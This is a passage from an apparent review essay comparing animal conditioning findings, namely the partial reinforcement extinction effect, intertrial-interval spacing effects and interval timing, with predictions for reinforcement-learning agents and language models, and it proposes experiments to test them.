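Unequal learning rates don't make the Rescorla–Wagner model predict more responding in extinction after partial reinforcement either. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, note that the model assumes faster learning from rewards than from omissions. If rewards teach three times as fast, V under 50% reinforcement settles near 0.75 instead of 0.5, which is closer to the continuously trained learner's V but still below it. As long as a higher V means more responding, the continuously trained learner should respond at least as much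 as the partially trained one at every point of extinction.

Measuring extinction as a percentage of trained responding can create the appearance of a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), in which responding persists longer after partial reinforcement. Suppose a learner presses with probability V, and V changes only on trials when it presses. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, pressing falls to half its trained level in about 10 extinction trials after continuous reinforcement and about 20 after partial reinforcement. But the continuously trained learner still presses more throughout, and it takes nearly 90 trials to reach a 10% chance of pressing, compared with nearly 80 for the partially trained learner. The partially trained learner seems persistent only because it presses less and so has fewer unrewarded presses to learn from.

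### Noticing that the reward has stopped

Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, argues that the animal is working out whether the rate or probability of reward has changed, and that a drop from a low rate is harder to detect than a drop from a high one.

A small calculation gives the right order. Let q be the probability of reward on a trial while the schedule is running, and suppose the learner starts with even odds that someone has switched the reward off. If the reward is off, an omission is certain. If it is still on, an omission has probability 1 − q. After n omissions in a row, the odds that it is off are

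(1 / (1 − q))ⁿ to 1.

When q, the probability that a response is reinforced, is 95%, the odds that reinforcement has stopped are 20:1 after one omission and 400:1 after two. When q is 50%, the odds are 64:1 after six omissions and 128:1 after seven. A learner that stops responding once the odds reach 100:1 therefore stops after 2 omissions when q is 95% and after 7 when q is 50%. This longer persistence after less frequent reinforcement is the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

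Here 95% represents continuous reinforcement, because no finite run of trials can show that a reward is certain. A learner that started with no idea of q, the probability of reward, and then saw 20 rewards in 20 trials would estimate q at 21/22, or about 95%. If the learner also allows for its uncertainty about q, the numbers become 2 and 9 instead of 2 and 7, so their order doesn't depend on treating the estimate as exact.

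Gallistel's main evidence comes from pigeons that learned to peck at a lit key, on schedules ranging from food on every trial to food on one trial in ten. The number of unrewarded trials before they stopped pecking grew in proportion to the number of training trials per reward, so the number of expected rewards that failed to arrive was about the same on every schedule. The formula above comes close to this for lean schedules. The learner needs 7 omissions at q = 50%, or 3.5 missing rewards, and 44 omissions at q = 10%, or 4.4 missing rewards. Gallistel's fuller calculation, which weighs the hypothesis of a change against the simpler one of no change, also predicts a roughly proportional increase.

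Gallistel also points to experiments from several laboratories in which adding unrewarded trials didn't change the number of rewards animals needed before they began to respond. A theory in which unrewarded trials reverse the effect of rewards should predict that animals would need more rewards.

His other objection concerns ratio schedules. If every unrewarded press counts as an omission, a delta-rule learner with α = 0.1 on a fixed-ratio 20 schedule keeps only 14% of its prediction after the 19 unrewarded presses before each pellet. It should press more slowly before every reward, whereas animals on variable schedules respond steadily. A much smaller α removes this slowdown, and deep networks usually learn in small steps, so the objection is stronger against fast-learning models of animals than against artificial agents.

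Change detection explains the ratio between schedules better than the absolute numbers. Gallistel concedes that it doesn't explain why the pigeons needed so many missing rewards. He suggests that some responses continue after the animal has noticed the change. In an unpublished experiment from his group, mice pressed a lever and poked their noses into a food hopper. When the pellets stopped, the poking ended quickly but the pressing went on much longer. Both responses lasted longer after partial reinforcement. Gallistel interprets the pressing as foraging, or checking whether food has come back, and the poking as an attempt to collect food that should already be there. An experimenter who recorded only the lever would overestimate how long the mice took to notice.

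*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* offers a related explanation, in which the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) comes from shifts in the learner's beliefs about which hidden state of the world it is in.

### Learning from the unrewarded trials

*Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) summarises two older theories that instead emphasise what the animal learns on unrewarded training trials. In Amsel's theory, a missing reward frustrates the animal, and because the next trial is sometimes rewarded, frustration becomes a signal for food. In Capaldi's, the signal is the memory of the last unrewarded trial. Under both theories, a partially trained animal has often been fed in the state that extinction produces, whereas a continuously trained animal has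 never experienced that state.

Adding Capaldi's idea to the delta-rule learner takes only one extra input, whether the last trial was rewarded, and a separate prediction for each case. The continuously trained learner has never seen the light after an unrewarded trial, so its prediction for that case is still 0, and it stops responding after one omission. The partially trained learner predicts 0.5 in both cases and keeps responding for 16 or 17 omissions. A neural network would carry some of its prediction over from one case to the other, which would shrink the PREE. The PREE would vanish if the continuously trained network carried over a prediction of 0.5 or more.

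*The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), a study of human choice, found support for a longer memory of this kind. Its best-fitting model assumed that people pick whatever was most rewarding on earlier occasions that followed the same sequence of four outcomes. After four omissions in a row, someone trained with partial reward can recall occasions when the next choice was rewarded, while someone trained with continuous reward has none to recall.

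Rescorla raised a difficulty for Amsel's and Capaldi's theories in 1999. He trained pigeons in sessions that mixed trials of a continuously rewarded cue with trials of a partially rewarded one. The birds had therefore met both cues while frustrated or while remembering an unrewarded trial, yet once rewards stopped, they still took longer to stop responding to the partially rewarded cue. Later experiments repeated the result in rats. This rules out an explanation based only on memory of the last trial, regardless of which cue appeared in it. The objection would not apply to the one-bit learner if it stored the outcome of the last trial with the same cue.

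Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, separated the effect of unrewarded trials from that of the overall rate of reward. Their rats learned that one cue brought one pellet per trial and another brought two. When the pellets stopped, there was no reliable difference in how quickly the two cues lost their effect, though the two-pellet cue should have lost its effect sooner if a drop from a richer schedule were easier to notice. The same experiments did show the usual partial reinforcement extinction effect when food followed a cue on only half its trials.

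This result counts against change detection based on the amount of food per trial, but not against detection based only on whether any food came, because food followed both cues on every trial.

Their later experiments are harder to reconcile with such a detector. Rats learned about a cue, A, alone and together with a second cue, X. When AX was rewarded on only some trials and A on every trial, the rats responded to AX for longer than to A during extinction. When the schedules were reversed, responding to both extinguished at the same speed. What the rats learned on unrewarded trials with A apparently carried over to AX, which contains A, whereas what they learned with AX stayed tied to X. A detector with separate records for A and AX would have produced a difference in both cases.

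An earlier experiment with rats found a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) when the rate of reward per second was matched. Sanderson and colleagues matched the rate in mice by comparing a 10-second cue that was rewarded half the time with a 20-second cue that was always rewarded. In two extinction experiments, they found no effect of the probability of reward. The mice had still learned the probabilities. On unrewarded trials, they searched the food tray more just after the end of a cue that had always been rewarded than after one that had been rewarded half the time. They seem to have used the rate to decide how much to respond during the cue, and the probability to decide what to expect at its end. The difference between the rat and mouse results could come from the species or from some detail of the training.

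Seitz and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which the animal stores two links between a cue and a response. Rewarded responses strengthen an excitatory link E, and unrewarded responses strengthen an inhibitory link I:

E ← E + 0.02(1 − E)

I ← I + 0.0015(1 − I)

The strength of the response is roughly excitation minus inhibition, adjusted for competing responses. Partial reinforcement builds up inhibition before extinction begins. Inhibition grows in smaller steps as it nears its ceiling, so Seitz and colleagues argue that it has less left to gain during extinction and the response declines more slowly. Their simulation of 1,000 learners produced a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

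The equations make this less convincing. If E has reached 1 and we ignore the competing responses, the strength of the response is 1 − I, and each unrewarded response multiplies it by 0.9985 whatever its history. The steps are smaller after partial reinforcement because the response is already weaker. That leaves the percentage effect described earlier, in which a learner that responds less meets fewer omissions per trial. Seitz and colleagues plot extinction as a share of the first day's responding, the measure in which this effect appears. They acknowledge another problem with their model. Given enough training, I catches up with E and responding to a partially rewarded cue should die out, which doesn't happen in animals.

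In their experiment, four pigeons pecked a key in the presence of coloured rectangles. One colour always brought a reward, and the other two did so on 25% of trials. For one of those two, the experimenters removed the key on unrewarded trials, so the birds saw the colour without a reward but could not peck. In extinction, pecking declined more slowly for the ordinary partially rewarded colour than for the colour that had always been rewarded. The decline did not differ reliably between the always-rewarded colour and the one with the missing key. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories predict persistence for both partially rewarded colours, so the result favours an explanation based on learning about the response itself.

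With only four birds, the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the two colours extinguished equally fast. Pecking jumped on the first day of extinction for the colour that had always been reinforced and for the one with the missing key, but not for the ordinary partially reinforced colour. The later percentages are relative to that day, and Seitz and colleagues say this jump accounts for much of their partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

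### When the effect is weak, absent or costly

Fear conditioning in mice is an exception to the usual pattern. Cazares (2025), in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, paired a tone with a foot shock and measured how long mice froze when they heard it. One group received a shock after every tone and another after half of the tones. During extinction, both groups heard 12 tones a day without shock for three days, and they stopped freezing at the same pace. The result was the same with longer tones, with twice as many training trials, and in an experiment that used weaker shocks and added a third group that received a shock after only 10% of tones.

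Earlier studies of fear in rodents had given mixed results, whereas Cazares describes the effect as consistent in studies of human fear. The mice received only three or six shocks a day for one or two days. After so few trials, a change detector's estimate of the schedule would still be uncertain, but the contrast between 100% and 10% is very large, so the failure is hard to explain in terms of change detection.

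A pause between training and extinction also weakens the effect. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) found this in rats and proposed that they became worse over time at retrieving memories of unrewarded trials, on which the effect depends. The paper explains spontaneous recovery in the same way, except that the memories are of unrewarded trials during extinction. Switching an artificial agent off between training and extinction should not, by itself, weaken the effect.

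In the human choice study, people trained with partial reward chose the favoured option somewhat more often in extinction, as the PREE predicts, but they had chosen it much less often during training, and that loss outweighed the gain. The net effect depended on the other option: partial reward helped overall when that option was unattractive and hurt when it was attractive.

### What to expect from each kind of agent

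The delta rule predicts that a value-based agent whose only input is the light will extinguish faster after partial reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement, the reverse of the PREE. A replay memory doesn't change this. Suppose the memory holds the last 1,000 trials and the agent's prediction keeps up with the average reward stored there. After continuous reinforcement, it takes 900 omissions for the average to fall to 0.1. After 50% reinforcement, it takes 800. An agent that also receives its last reward as an input, or that has a recurrent state, could show a PREE for Capaldi's reason. Two agents with the same learning rule can therefore give opposite results if the designer gives them different inputs.

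Policy-gradient agents are a separate case, because on average their updates don't extinguish a response that costs nothing. Suppose that each press costs c and pays 1 with probability q. Over T training trials the log-odds of pressing rise at a rate proportional to q − c, and in extinction they fall at a rate proportional to c. The factor that slows learning near certainty is the same on the way up as on the way down, so it cancels. Undoing the training takes, on average,

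T(q − c) / c

trials. With c = 0.1, that is 9T after continuous reinforcement and 4T after 50% reinforcement. If the partially trained agent gets twice as many trials, so that both earn the same number of rewards, it takes 8T. The order is reversed either way, though by much less in the second comparison. This assumes two possible actions, a constant learning rate and no entropy bonus, and single runs will scatter around the average.

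A meta-trained recurrent agent, one whose training on many tasks has taught it to learn within an episode, should show a PREE only if those tasks included rewards that switch off. Wang and colleagues' bandit agent trained on levers whose reward probabilities stayed fixed within each episode. Under those conditions, the best response to an omission is to adjust a running estimate of the lever's reward probability. Suppose that every probability was equally likely beforehand and that another lever is known to give a reward 30% of the time. An ideal learner would need 49 omissions before its estimate for the first lever fell below 30% if it had seen 20 rewards in 20 trials, but only 15 if it had seen 10 rewards in 20 trials. This strongly reversed PREE is correct when levers never switch off. If levers sometimes do, an omission after 20 straight rewards suggests that the lever has switched off,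 so the learner should give up sooner after continuous reinforcement than after partial reinforcement.

The nearest evidence from trained networks comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They built a text puzzle in which, for example, a key opens a chest. Normally the key works 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, so that the key never works and a second tool does. They trained small GPT-style networks from scratch on 9 million games, played by a script that switched tools with exactly the probability, given the failures so far, that the lock had changed. If locks change with probability ν, that probability after k failures is

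π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) 0.2ᵏ).

The networks closely matched the formula. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the formula puts 21% on the other tool after one failure and 57% after two, and the networks put 22% and 56%. For a lock that changes 30% of the time, the networks put 67% on the other tool after one failure. They had learned from their training games how much a failure should count, and they applied this during a game without any change in their weights.

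Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the networks further with GRPO, rewarding only wins. This made the choices more decisive. For the reliable lock, the share of choices going to the other tool after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, because trying the key again was still the better choice. After two failures, the share rose from 56% to 77%. But when the timely switch had appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Reward training made the switch even rarer, since the networks almost never tried the other tool and the key usually worked. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. An agent may therefore persist after a failure because it has hardly ever tried stopping, whatever its reward schedule was.

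The experiment doesn't test the PREE, because it varied how often locks change but kept the key working 80% of the time in every game. The formula does predict what would happen if the key's reliability varied. Suppose a lock changes 5% of the time and the next attempt is the last. Switching becomes the better bet after one failure if the key normally works 95% of the time, after two if it works 80% of the time, and after four if it works 50% of the time. A network that matches its training games as closely as these networks did should then show a PREE, provided that those games covered all three reliabilities.

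There is less evidence for language models with ordinary pretraining. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the same decisions to OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the model's final version switched 95% of the time for weakly associated pairings and 74% of the time for strongly associated ones, which might come from a lot of text about, say, keys and chests. Part of this difference existed before the failure, when the model was already less likely to switch for strong pairings. The model couldn't play whole games reliably enough for reward training.

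Two reversal experiments point toward a partial reinforcement extinction effect but do not test for it. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, correct answers were always rewarded, and in sessions classed as showing inference, language models and humans changed their other answers too after one unexpected zero reward. Sessions were classed this way only if accuracy was above chance on the trial right after the first error, so the fast change is partly built into the selection. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Centaur reversed weakly on a bandit task whose better option was rewarded 80% of the time and whose worse option was rewarded 20% of the time. Change was slower when reward was unreliable, as in animals, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, and Centaur may simply be bad at the bandit task.

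Card sorting fits the same loose pattern. Feedback followed the hidden rule on every match, and *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* found that all its language models except DeepSeek got more matches right than people did. The evidence lacks a test that keeps the model and task the same and varies only the reliability of the feedback.

### The missing comparison

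A limited search, mostly of preprints, found no experiment that put some copies of a deep agent or a language model on partial reinforcement and others on continuous reinforcement, then compared their extinction. The experiment would need few resources. It requires copies of one untrained agent and at least three schedules: a reward of 1 on every trial, 1 on a random half of trials, and 0.5 on every trial.

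The half-size reward is the important control because it has the same average as partial reinforcement but no omissions, like the one and two pellets Harris and colleagues used. If the agent follows a delta rule, the half-size and partial groups should stop responding at about the same time, and both before the full-reward group. If the agent learns from omissions or detects changes, the partial group should outlast both others. Adding a second partial group with twice as many trials would allow comparisons at equal numbers of rewards as well as equal numbers of trials. Responding should be reported in absolute terms as well as a percentage. Pressing should carry a small penalty, or a policy-gradient agent may never stop under any schedule.

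A positive result would still leave the cause open, but some possible causes can be tested directly in agents. Removing the last reward from the agent's inputs should abolish a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) that depends on remembering the previous trial. Preventing the agent from pressing on unrewarded training trials would repeat the missing-key test of Seitz and colleagues, with as many copies of the agent as the experimenter wants. Freezing the weights during extinction would show whether the network's recurrent state or context alone can produce the effect.

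For meta-trained agents, the decisive manipulation happens during meta-training. Two sets of networks with the same architecture would train on the same levers, except that for one set, a lever can stop giving rewards altogether partway through an episode. The networks in that set should stop pressing sooner after continuous reward than after partial reward, and the other networks should stop sooner after partial reward.

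Textbooks on learning commonly cover the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), so a prompt about rats and pellets might lead a language model to reproduce the published result. Made-up cues and neutral outcomes would reduce that risk. The prompt would have to show each omitted reward as an explicit zero, and the partial and continuous histories should be equally long, so that a difference in persistence can't come from the amount of text.

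## Time between trials and time to reward

Extinction and partial reinforcement change whether a trial ends in reward. An experimenter can also keep every reward and change only the intertrial interval (ITI), the wait before the next trial. Psychologists largely ignored the ITI until the late 1970s because nothing happens during it in most experiments. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, the Gibbon and Jenkins laboratories then found that it greatly affects how fast animals learn.

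Animals learn in fewer trials when the trials are further apart. Gibbon's laboratory also varied the length of the cue and found that the number of trials depended on the ratio C/T, where C is the average time between rewards and T is the length of the cue, and not on either duration alone. For example, a rat should need about as many trials with a 10-second light and food every 100 seconds as with a 1-minute light and food every 10 minutes, because the ratio is 10 in both cases.

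### Ten times the spacing, a tenth of the trials

In the preprint *Few-shot learning*, Burke, Jeong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect continues at much wider spacings than most earlier studies had used. They held thirsty mice in front of a spout, played a quarter-second tone, and delivered a drop of sugar water one second after the tone ended. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and another about 600 seconds. Daily sessions lasted about an hour, so the 60-second group had 50 trials a day and the 600-second group had six.

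A mouse that has learned what the tone means licks before the drop arrives. The 60-second group started doing this after 94 trials on average, and the 600-second group after 8.8. By then, both groups had spent roughly an hour and a half in training. Both ended up licking about four times a second, so the wider spacing affected how many trials the mice needed to learn but not how strongly they responded. The average of 94 excludes two mice that never learned.

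The 600-second mice also had fewer trials a day, which might have kept the tone novel and made it easier to notice. Burke and colleagues therefore trained a third group with 60-second spacing but only six trials a day. Late in training, these mice licked 0.7 times a second in response to the tone, compared with 3.7 for the 600-second group after the same number of trials, so having fewer trials a day doesn't explain the result.

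In some of the mice, the researchers also measured the release of dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists believe carries the brain's prediction error. The tone began to trigger dopamine release at trial 36 in the 60-second group and between trials 3 and 4 in the 600-second group. Licking began 59 trials later in the 60-second group and 5 trials later in the 600-second group, so both the dopamine response and the licking that followed it took about a tenth as many trials to develop at the wider spacing.

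The final dopamine response didn't scale in this way. In the 600-second group, it reached 47% of the largest response to the drop, compared with 31% in the 60-second group. Some of this difference may reflect the current spacing between trials rather than how the mice learned. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice that already knew a virtual-reality task showed a larger dopamine response at the start of a trial when the ITI was long than when it was short.

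*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, 2025) provides the raw data for the version of this work that *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2026. The data cover 126 mice, up from 50 in the preprint.

### Time between rewards, or a ratio of two times

In the preprint, every trial was rewarded and the tone stayed the same, so the intertrial interval (ITI), the time between rewards and the ratio C/T all grew about tenfold together. The result therefore can't show which of them sets the rate of learning. The title of the journal version names the time between rewards.

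Evidence from rats favours the ratio. In *Information, certainty, and learning*, C/T predicted how many trials the rats needed to learn even when the analysis controlled for C, but C added no predictive power when the analysis controlled for C/T. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* reports a more direct test, in which doubling the average time between rewards from 20 to 40 seconds, with the ratio unchanged, had no detectable effect on the number of pellets rats needed to learn. But the ratios in that test ranged only from 2 to 5, far below those in the mouse experiment, so the time between rewards could still matter by itself at wide spacings.

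Partial reinforcement can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose an experimenter rewards only a random half of trials on the 60-second schedule, so that rewards come about 120 seconds apart. If the time between rewards sets the rate of learning, a mouse should need 47 rewards instead of 94, which would still take about 94 trials. If the ratio sets it, the mouse should still need 94 rewards, and so about 188 trials, because the time it spends hearing the tone per reward also doubles, leaving the ratio unchanged. In the experiments that Gallistel cites, extra unrewarded trials didn't change the number of rewards animals needed, which fits the ratio account better.

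### Why wider spacing shouldn't help a standard agent

The delta rule contains neither the ITI nor the ratio. If every trial ends in a reward of 1, the prediction after n trials is

Vₙ = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.1, the delta rule's estimate passes 0.9 on the 22nd trial, whether the trials are a second or a day apart. If learning per trial grew in proportion to the spacing, as it did in the mice, making the interval between trials ten times longer would cut this to two or three trials. For the delta rule to match that, one trial would have to produce as much learning as ten do at α = 0.1, which requires raising α to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The rule has no mechanism for raising α when trials are further apart.

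Temporal-difference learning represents time, so it could respond to the gap between trials. Burke and colleagues simulated a version in which both the tone and the drop set off a series of internal states that continue into the ITI. It learned faster with a 60-second ITI than with a 6-second one, but hardly improved beyond that, needing 92.0 trials at 60 seconds and 91.5 at 600. A spacing effect at short intervals is therefore compatible with temporal-difference learning. The evidence against this version is that the effect continues at long intervals in animals.

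Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model called ANCCR, which learns by looking back from each reward. It compares the strength of the tone's memory when a reward arrives with its average strength. In their simulation, this memory fades with a time constant of 200 seconds, so about 74% of it remains after 60 seconds and 5% after 600. When trials are 60 seconds apart, the memory of one tone is still strong when the next one sounds. This raises the average, so the memory's strength at reward exceeds it by less. The model learned in 126 trials with 60-second spacing and in about 12 with 600-second spacing.

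This matches the tenfold difference well, but the match depends on a time constant that lies between the two spacings. In the model's 60-second condition, the dopamine response started at trial 82, more than twice as late as in the mice.

*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter published before the journal article, argues that the new theory poses useful challenges but doesn't replace temporal-difference models, because they explain a wide range of observations. Temporal-difference models with suitable states for the interval between trials can also explain some findings about contingency that conflict with ANCCR.

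*A Passage-of-time Model of the Cerebellar Purkinje Cell* (2016) describes a different kind of mechanism. The simulated brain cell uses up part of a reserve on each trial. A long interval between trials gives the reserve time to refill, so the cell learns in fewer trials. Once the reserve is full, waiting longer shouldn't reduce the number of trials further.

### What happens to the wait in a simulator or a prompt

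Many agents start the next trial immediately, and if each trial is a separate episode, the reset between episodes also erases any trace of a wait. An intertrial interval (ITI) therefore requires many trials in one continuing episode, with empty steps between them. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) does this in its operant conditioning benchmark, a set of simple control problems that draw the gap between cues at random from a range the experimenter sets.

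Adding empty steps between trials shouldn't by itself produce a spacing effect. For example, an agent that trains at every step on a random batch from its replay memory makes about ten times as many updates per trial when the wait between trials is 600 steps instead of 60. But the steps with the cue and the reward then make up about a tenth as large a share of its memory, so the agent replays each rewarded step about as often as it would with the shorter wait.

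The cancellation can fail for reasons unrelated to measuring time. Some agents replay surprising steps more often than others, and an uneventful wait contains few surprises, so the extra updates would go mostly to the trials. The widely used optimiser Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it could also make up for the smaller share of useful steps. An agent with either feature might learn more per trial at a long ITI simply because it trains more per trial.

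Burke and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their mice, that the brain replays past trials while the mouse waits for the next one. They can't rule it out, but they point out that replay would have to make up almost exactly for the missing nine out of ten trials. In an artificial agent, the experimenter can check this by fixing the number of updates per trial.

A model reading a prompt can only tell how much time has passed from the text, so the experimenter could add timestamps or a sentence such as "ten minutes pass", which the model may or may not use. Filler text between trials has a different effect, because it lengthens the input and can push early trials out of the context window. In linear attention with decaying memory, filler would also weaken what the network had learned from earlier trials. Wider spacing would then slow learning, whereas in animals it speeds learning.

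An agent's learning can depend on the intertrial interval (ITI) only if the wait changes something the agent receives or stores, and that change lasts until the next trial. For a network with frozen weights, the spacing must also have varied across its training tasks and carried information about the cue. Otherwise, training would not have favored using the spacing.

Even a network trained on informative spacings might show a much smaller effect than the mice did. An ideal learner could weigh two hypotheses: either the tone always brings a drop 1.25 seconds later, or drops come at random at the same average rate. The chance that a random drop falls within 1.25 seconds of a tone's onset is about 1 in 48 when drops come every 60 seconds on average, and 1 in 480 when they come every 600 seconds. Each pairing therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 48 at the narrower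 spacing and 480 at the wider one. The learner reaches any given level of confidence in fewer pairings at the wider spacing, but only by a factor of about 1.6 (log 480 / log 48), compared with the tenfold improvement in the mice.

### Agents that measure an interval

The ITI can affect what an agent learns only if something in the agent or its surroundings keeps track of time. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) showed early on that this can happen without a built-in clock. In Psychlab, the simulated testing room described earlier, the agent saw a red flash, then a yellow flash 10 to 100 frames later. It then had to wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target, and it earned a reward if it came close enough.

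One version of the agent had an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that persists from step to step. It learned the task almost perfectly and also handled intervals it had not trained on. The network timed the intervals by counting up and then down. Deverett and colleagues found that activity across its 128 memory units rose steadily between the flashes, then fell after the yellow flash, reaching its starting level when the same amount of time had passed.

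The other version was a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier steps. It still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, by using its movements to keep time. After the red flash, its gaze drifted along a fixed path across the screen, and at the yellow flash it turned onto another path towards the target. A longer first interval took the gaze further along the first path, so its position indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment in which rats timed an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements.

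An agent can therefore behave as if it had an internal clock when the timing information is actually in its surroundings. Preventing the feedforward agent from moving its gaze during the interval should destroy its timing. The LSTM agent, which kept its gaze almost still during the interval, should be much less affected.

A network can also learn to time an interval without counting. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes an agent whose units oscillated at frequencies that matched the interval it had to time. A separate part of the network used these oscillations to respond at the right moment, which resembles one theory of how the brain keeps time.

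*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of network on timing tasks set in a simulated kitchen: a convolutional network without memory, an LSTM, and a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), which is modelled more closely on biological neurons. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units.

In one task, the agent put an onion in an oven, then had to judge whether the cooking time was the short or the long interval it had learned and deliver the soup to the matching counter. Pednekar and colleagues trained agents on 14 pairs of intervals, then also tested them on durations between the short and long ones.

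| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Share of those runs that told short from long |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The small recurrent networks have perfect scores in the last column, but most of their runs never learned to deliver soup. The convolutional network learned to deliver soup but did much worse than Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent did on its own task, possibly because the kitchen is a grid of at most 15 squares, some occupied by counters. That leaves the network few distinct positions to use as a clock for intervals of up to 32 steps.

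The larger recurrent networks changed gradually from "short" to "long" as the duration increased, as people do, but they switched at a different point, so they may judge time differently. People's switching point is near or somewhat below the ordinary average of the two intervals, whereas the agents' was closer to the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For intervals of 2 and 32 steps, the human pattern would put the switch at about 15 steps, while the agents' pattern puts it at 10 or less.

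Which network did better also depended on the task. When agents had to learn five cooking times, each with its own signal and some margin for error, 83% of CTRNN runs succeeded within the training budget, compared with 42% of LSTM runs. When the agents had to hit the time exactly, the CTRNNs failed even with a single cooking time, but the LSTMs could do it.

### Fixed-interval, variable-interval and ratio schedules

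On fixed-interval schedules, animals typically pause after each reward and then press faster as the next one approaches. *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (2024) calls this pattern scalloping, after the shape it makes on a graph of total presses.

*Chronocooked* includes a version of this schedule. The soup took between 4 and 24 steps to cook, and the oven gave no sign when it was ready. Checking too early had no effect and carried no penalty, so the best policy was to check at every step, which requires no sense of time. The convolutional network followed this policy almost exactly. The recurrent networks with at least 125 units waited before they began checking, and they waited longer when the soup took longer. The LSTM's waits were generally closer to the real cooking time.

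Pednekar and colleagues recorded the moment when an agent began checking at every step until it got the soup. This corresponds to the animal's pause, but it doesn't show the acceleration. An agent that switched abruptly from waiting to checking could still produce a smooth average curve if it switched at different times on different trials.

The agents' errors also did not follow the animal pattern, in which the typical error grows in proportion to the length of the interval. None of the networks met all of Pednekar and colleagues' criteria for this pattern. Waiting earned these agents nothing, so it remains unclear why the recurrent networks waited. A small penalty for each check would give them a reason to time the interval accurately.

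Hand-built models can reproduce the fixed-interval curve more fully. The model in *Adaptive Drift-Diffusion Process to Learn Time Intervals* (2011) learned intervals in fewer than 20 trials, regardless of their length, and its average responses closely matched the animal curve. But its designers used animal data to set when responding begins, about 85% of the way through the interval, so that part of the match isn't an independent success.

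The formulas given earlier for ratio and variable-interval schedules imply that an agent's reward will level off at high response rates only on the interval schedule. Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues found the same pattern by simulation in *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions* (2021). At 40 presses a minute, one more press per minute earns an extra 0.05 pellets a minute on a variable-ratio 20 schedule, but only about 0.002 on a variable-interval 30-second schedule if the presses fall at random in time.

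If pressing carries no penalty, even a small increase in reward justifies pressing faster, so the best constant rate on either schedule is the fastest possible. If each press carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 pellets, the best rate is still the fastest possible on the ratio schedule, but it is 18 presses a minute on the interval schedule. A reward-maximising agent should therefore respond faster on ratio schedules, as animals do, only if pressing carries a penalty. This remains a prediction because none of the timing studies above compared the two schedules.

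### Learning at the same speed on different time scales

Animals need about the same number of trials when an experimenter stretches the delay before the reward and the time between trials by the same factor, because the ratio C/T doesn't change. A basic temporal-difference learner needs more trials when the delay contains more steps, because value moves back towards the cue by only one step per trial. The cue has no value until the 10th trial if the reward comes 10 steps later, or until the 100th if it comes 100 steps later. Updates that span several steps reduce the number of trials needed, but discounting still lowers the cue's value as the number of steps grows.

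Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, gave agents a memory designed to cope with stretched intervals. After an event, its units become active one after another, with peaks spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the main version, eight units covered 1 to 1,000 steps, so each peaked about 2.7 times later than the one before. Units with later peaks stay active for longer. If every interval becomes 2.7 times longer, the same pattern of activity appears one unit further along, so the problem for the rest of the network is similar at both scales.

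The researchers compared this memory, called CogRNN, with an LSTM and a simple recurrent network. Their tasks included judging whether an interval was short or long, comparing two intervals, and remembering a stimulus across a delay. They trained separate agents at different time scales, with intervals in the interval-judging task ranging from 30–48 steps at the shortest scale to 300–480 at the longest. The CogRNN agents performed well on all these tasks and learned at similar speeds across scales. The other agents' learning speed depended on the scale, and they never learned the 3D version of the interval-judging task.

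In a further test, Kabir and colleagues added layers that ignore where the pattern appears along the memory. They trained agents on one time scale and then made everything two or four times slower. The agents with the added layers performed perfectly without more training, while the agents with a simple recurrent network failed.

CogRNN reproduces one part of the animal result: stretching the intervals inside a trial hardly affects how many trials it needs. But its designers built this property in, and it holds only for intervals within the range that the memory covers. The experiments also didn't vary the time between trials (the ITI), which is the only interval Burke and colleagues lengthened. A memory that represents long and short intervals equally easily doesn't by itself make an agent learn more from each trial after a long wait. In the simpler tasks, the agents updated their weights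 once per trial, whatever its length.

### Varying the wait between trials

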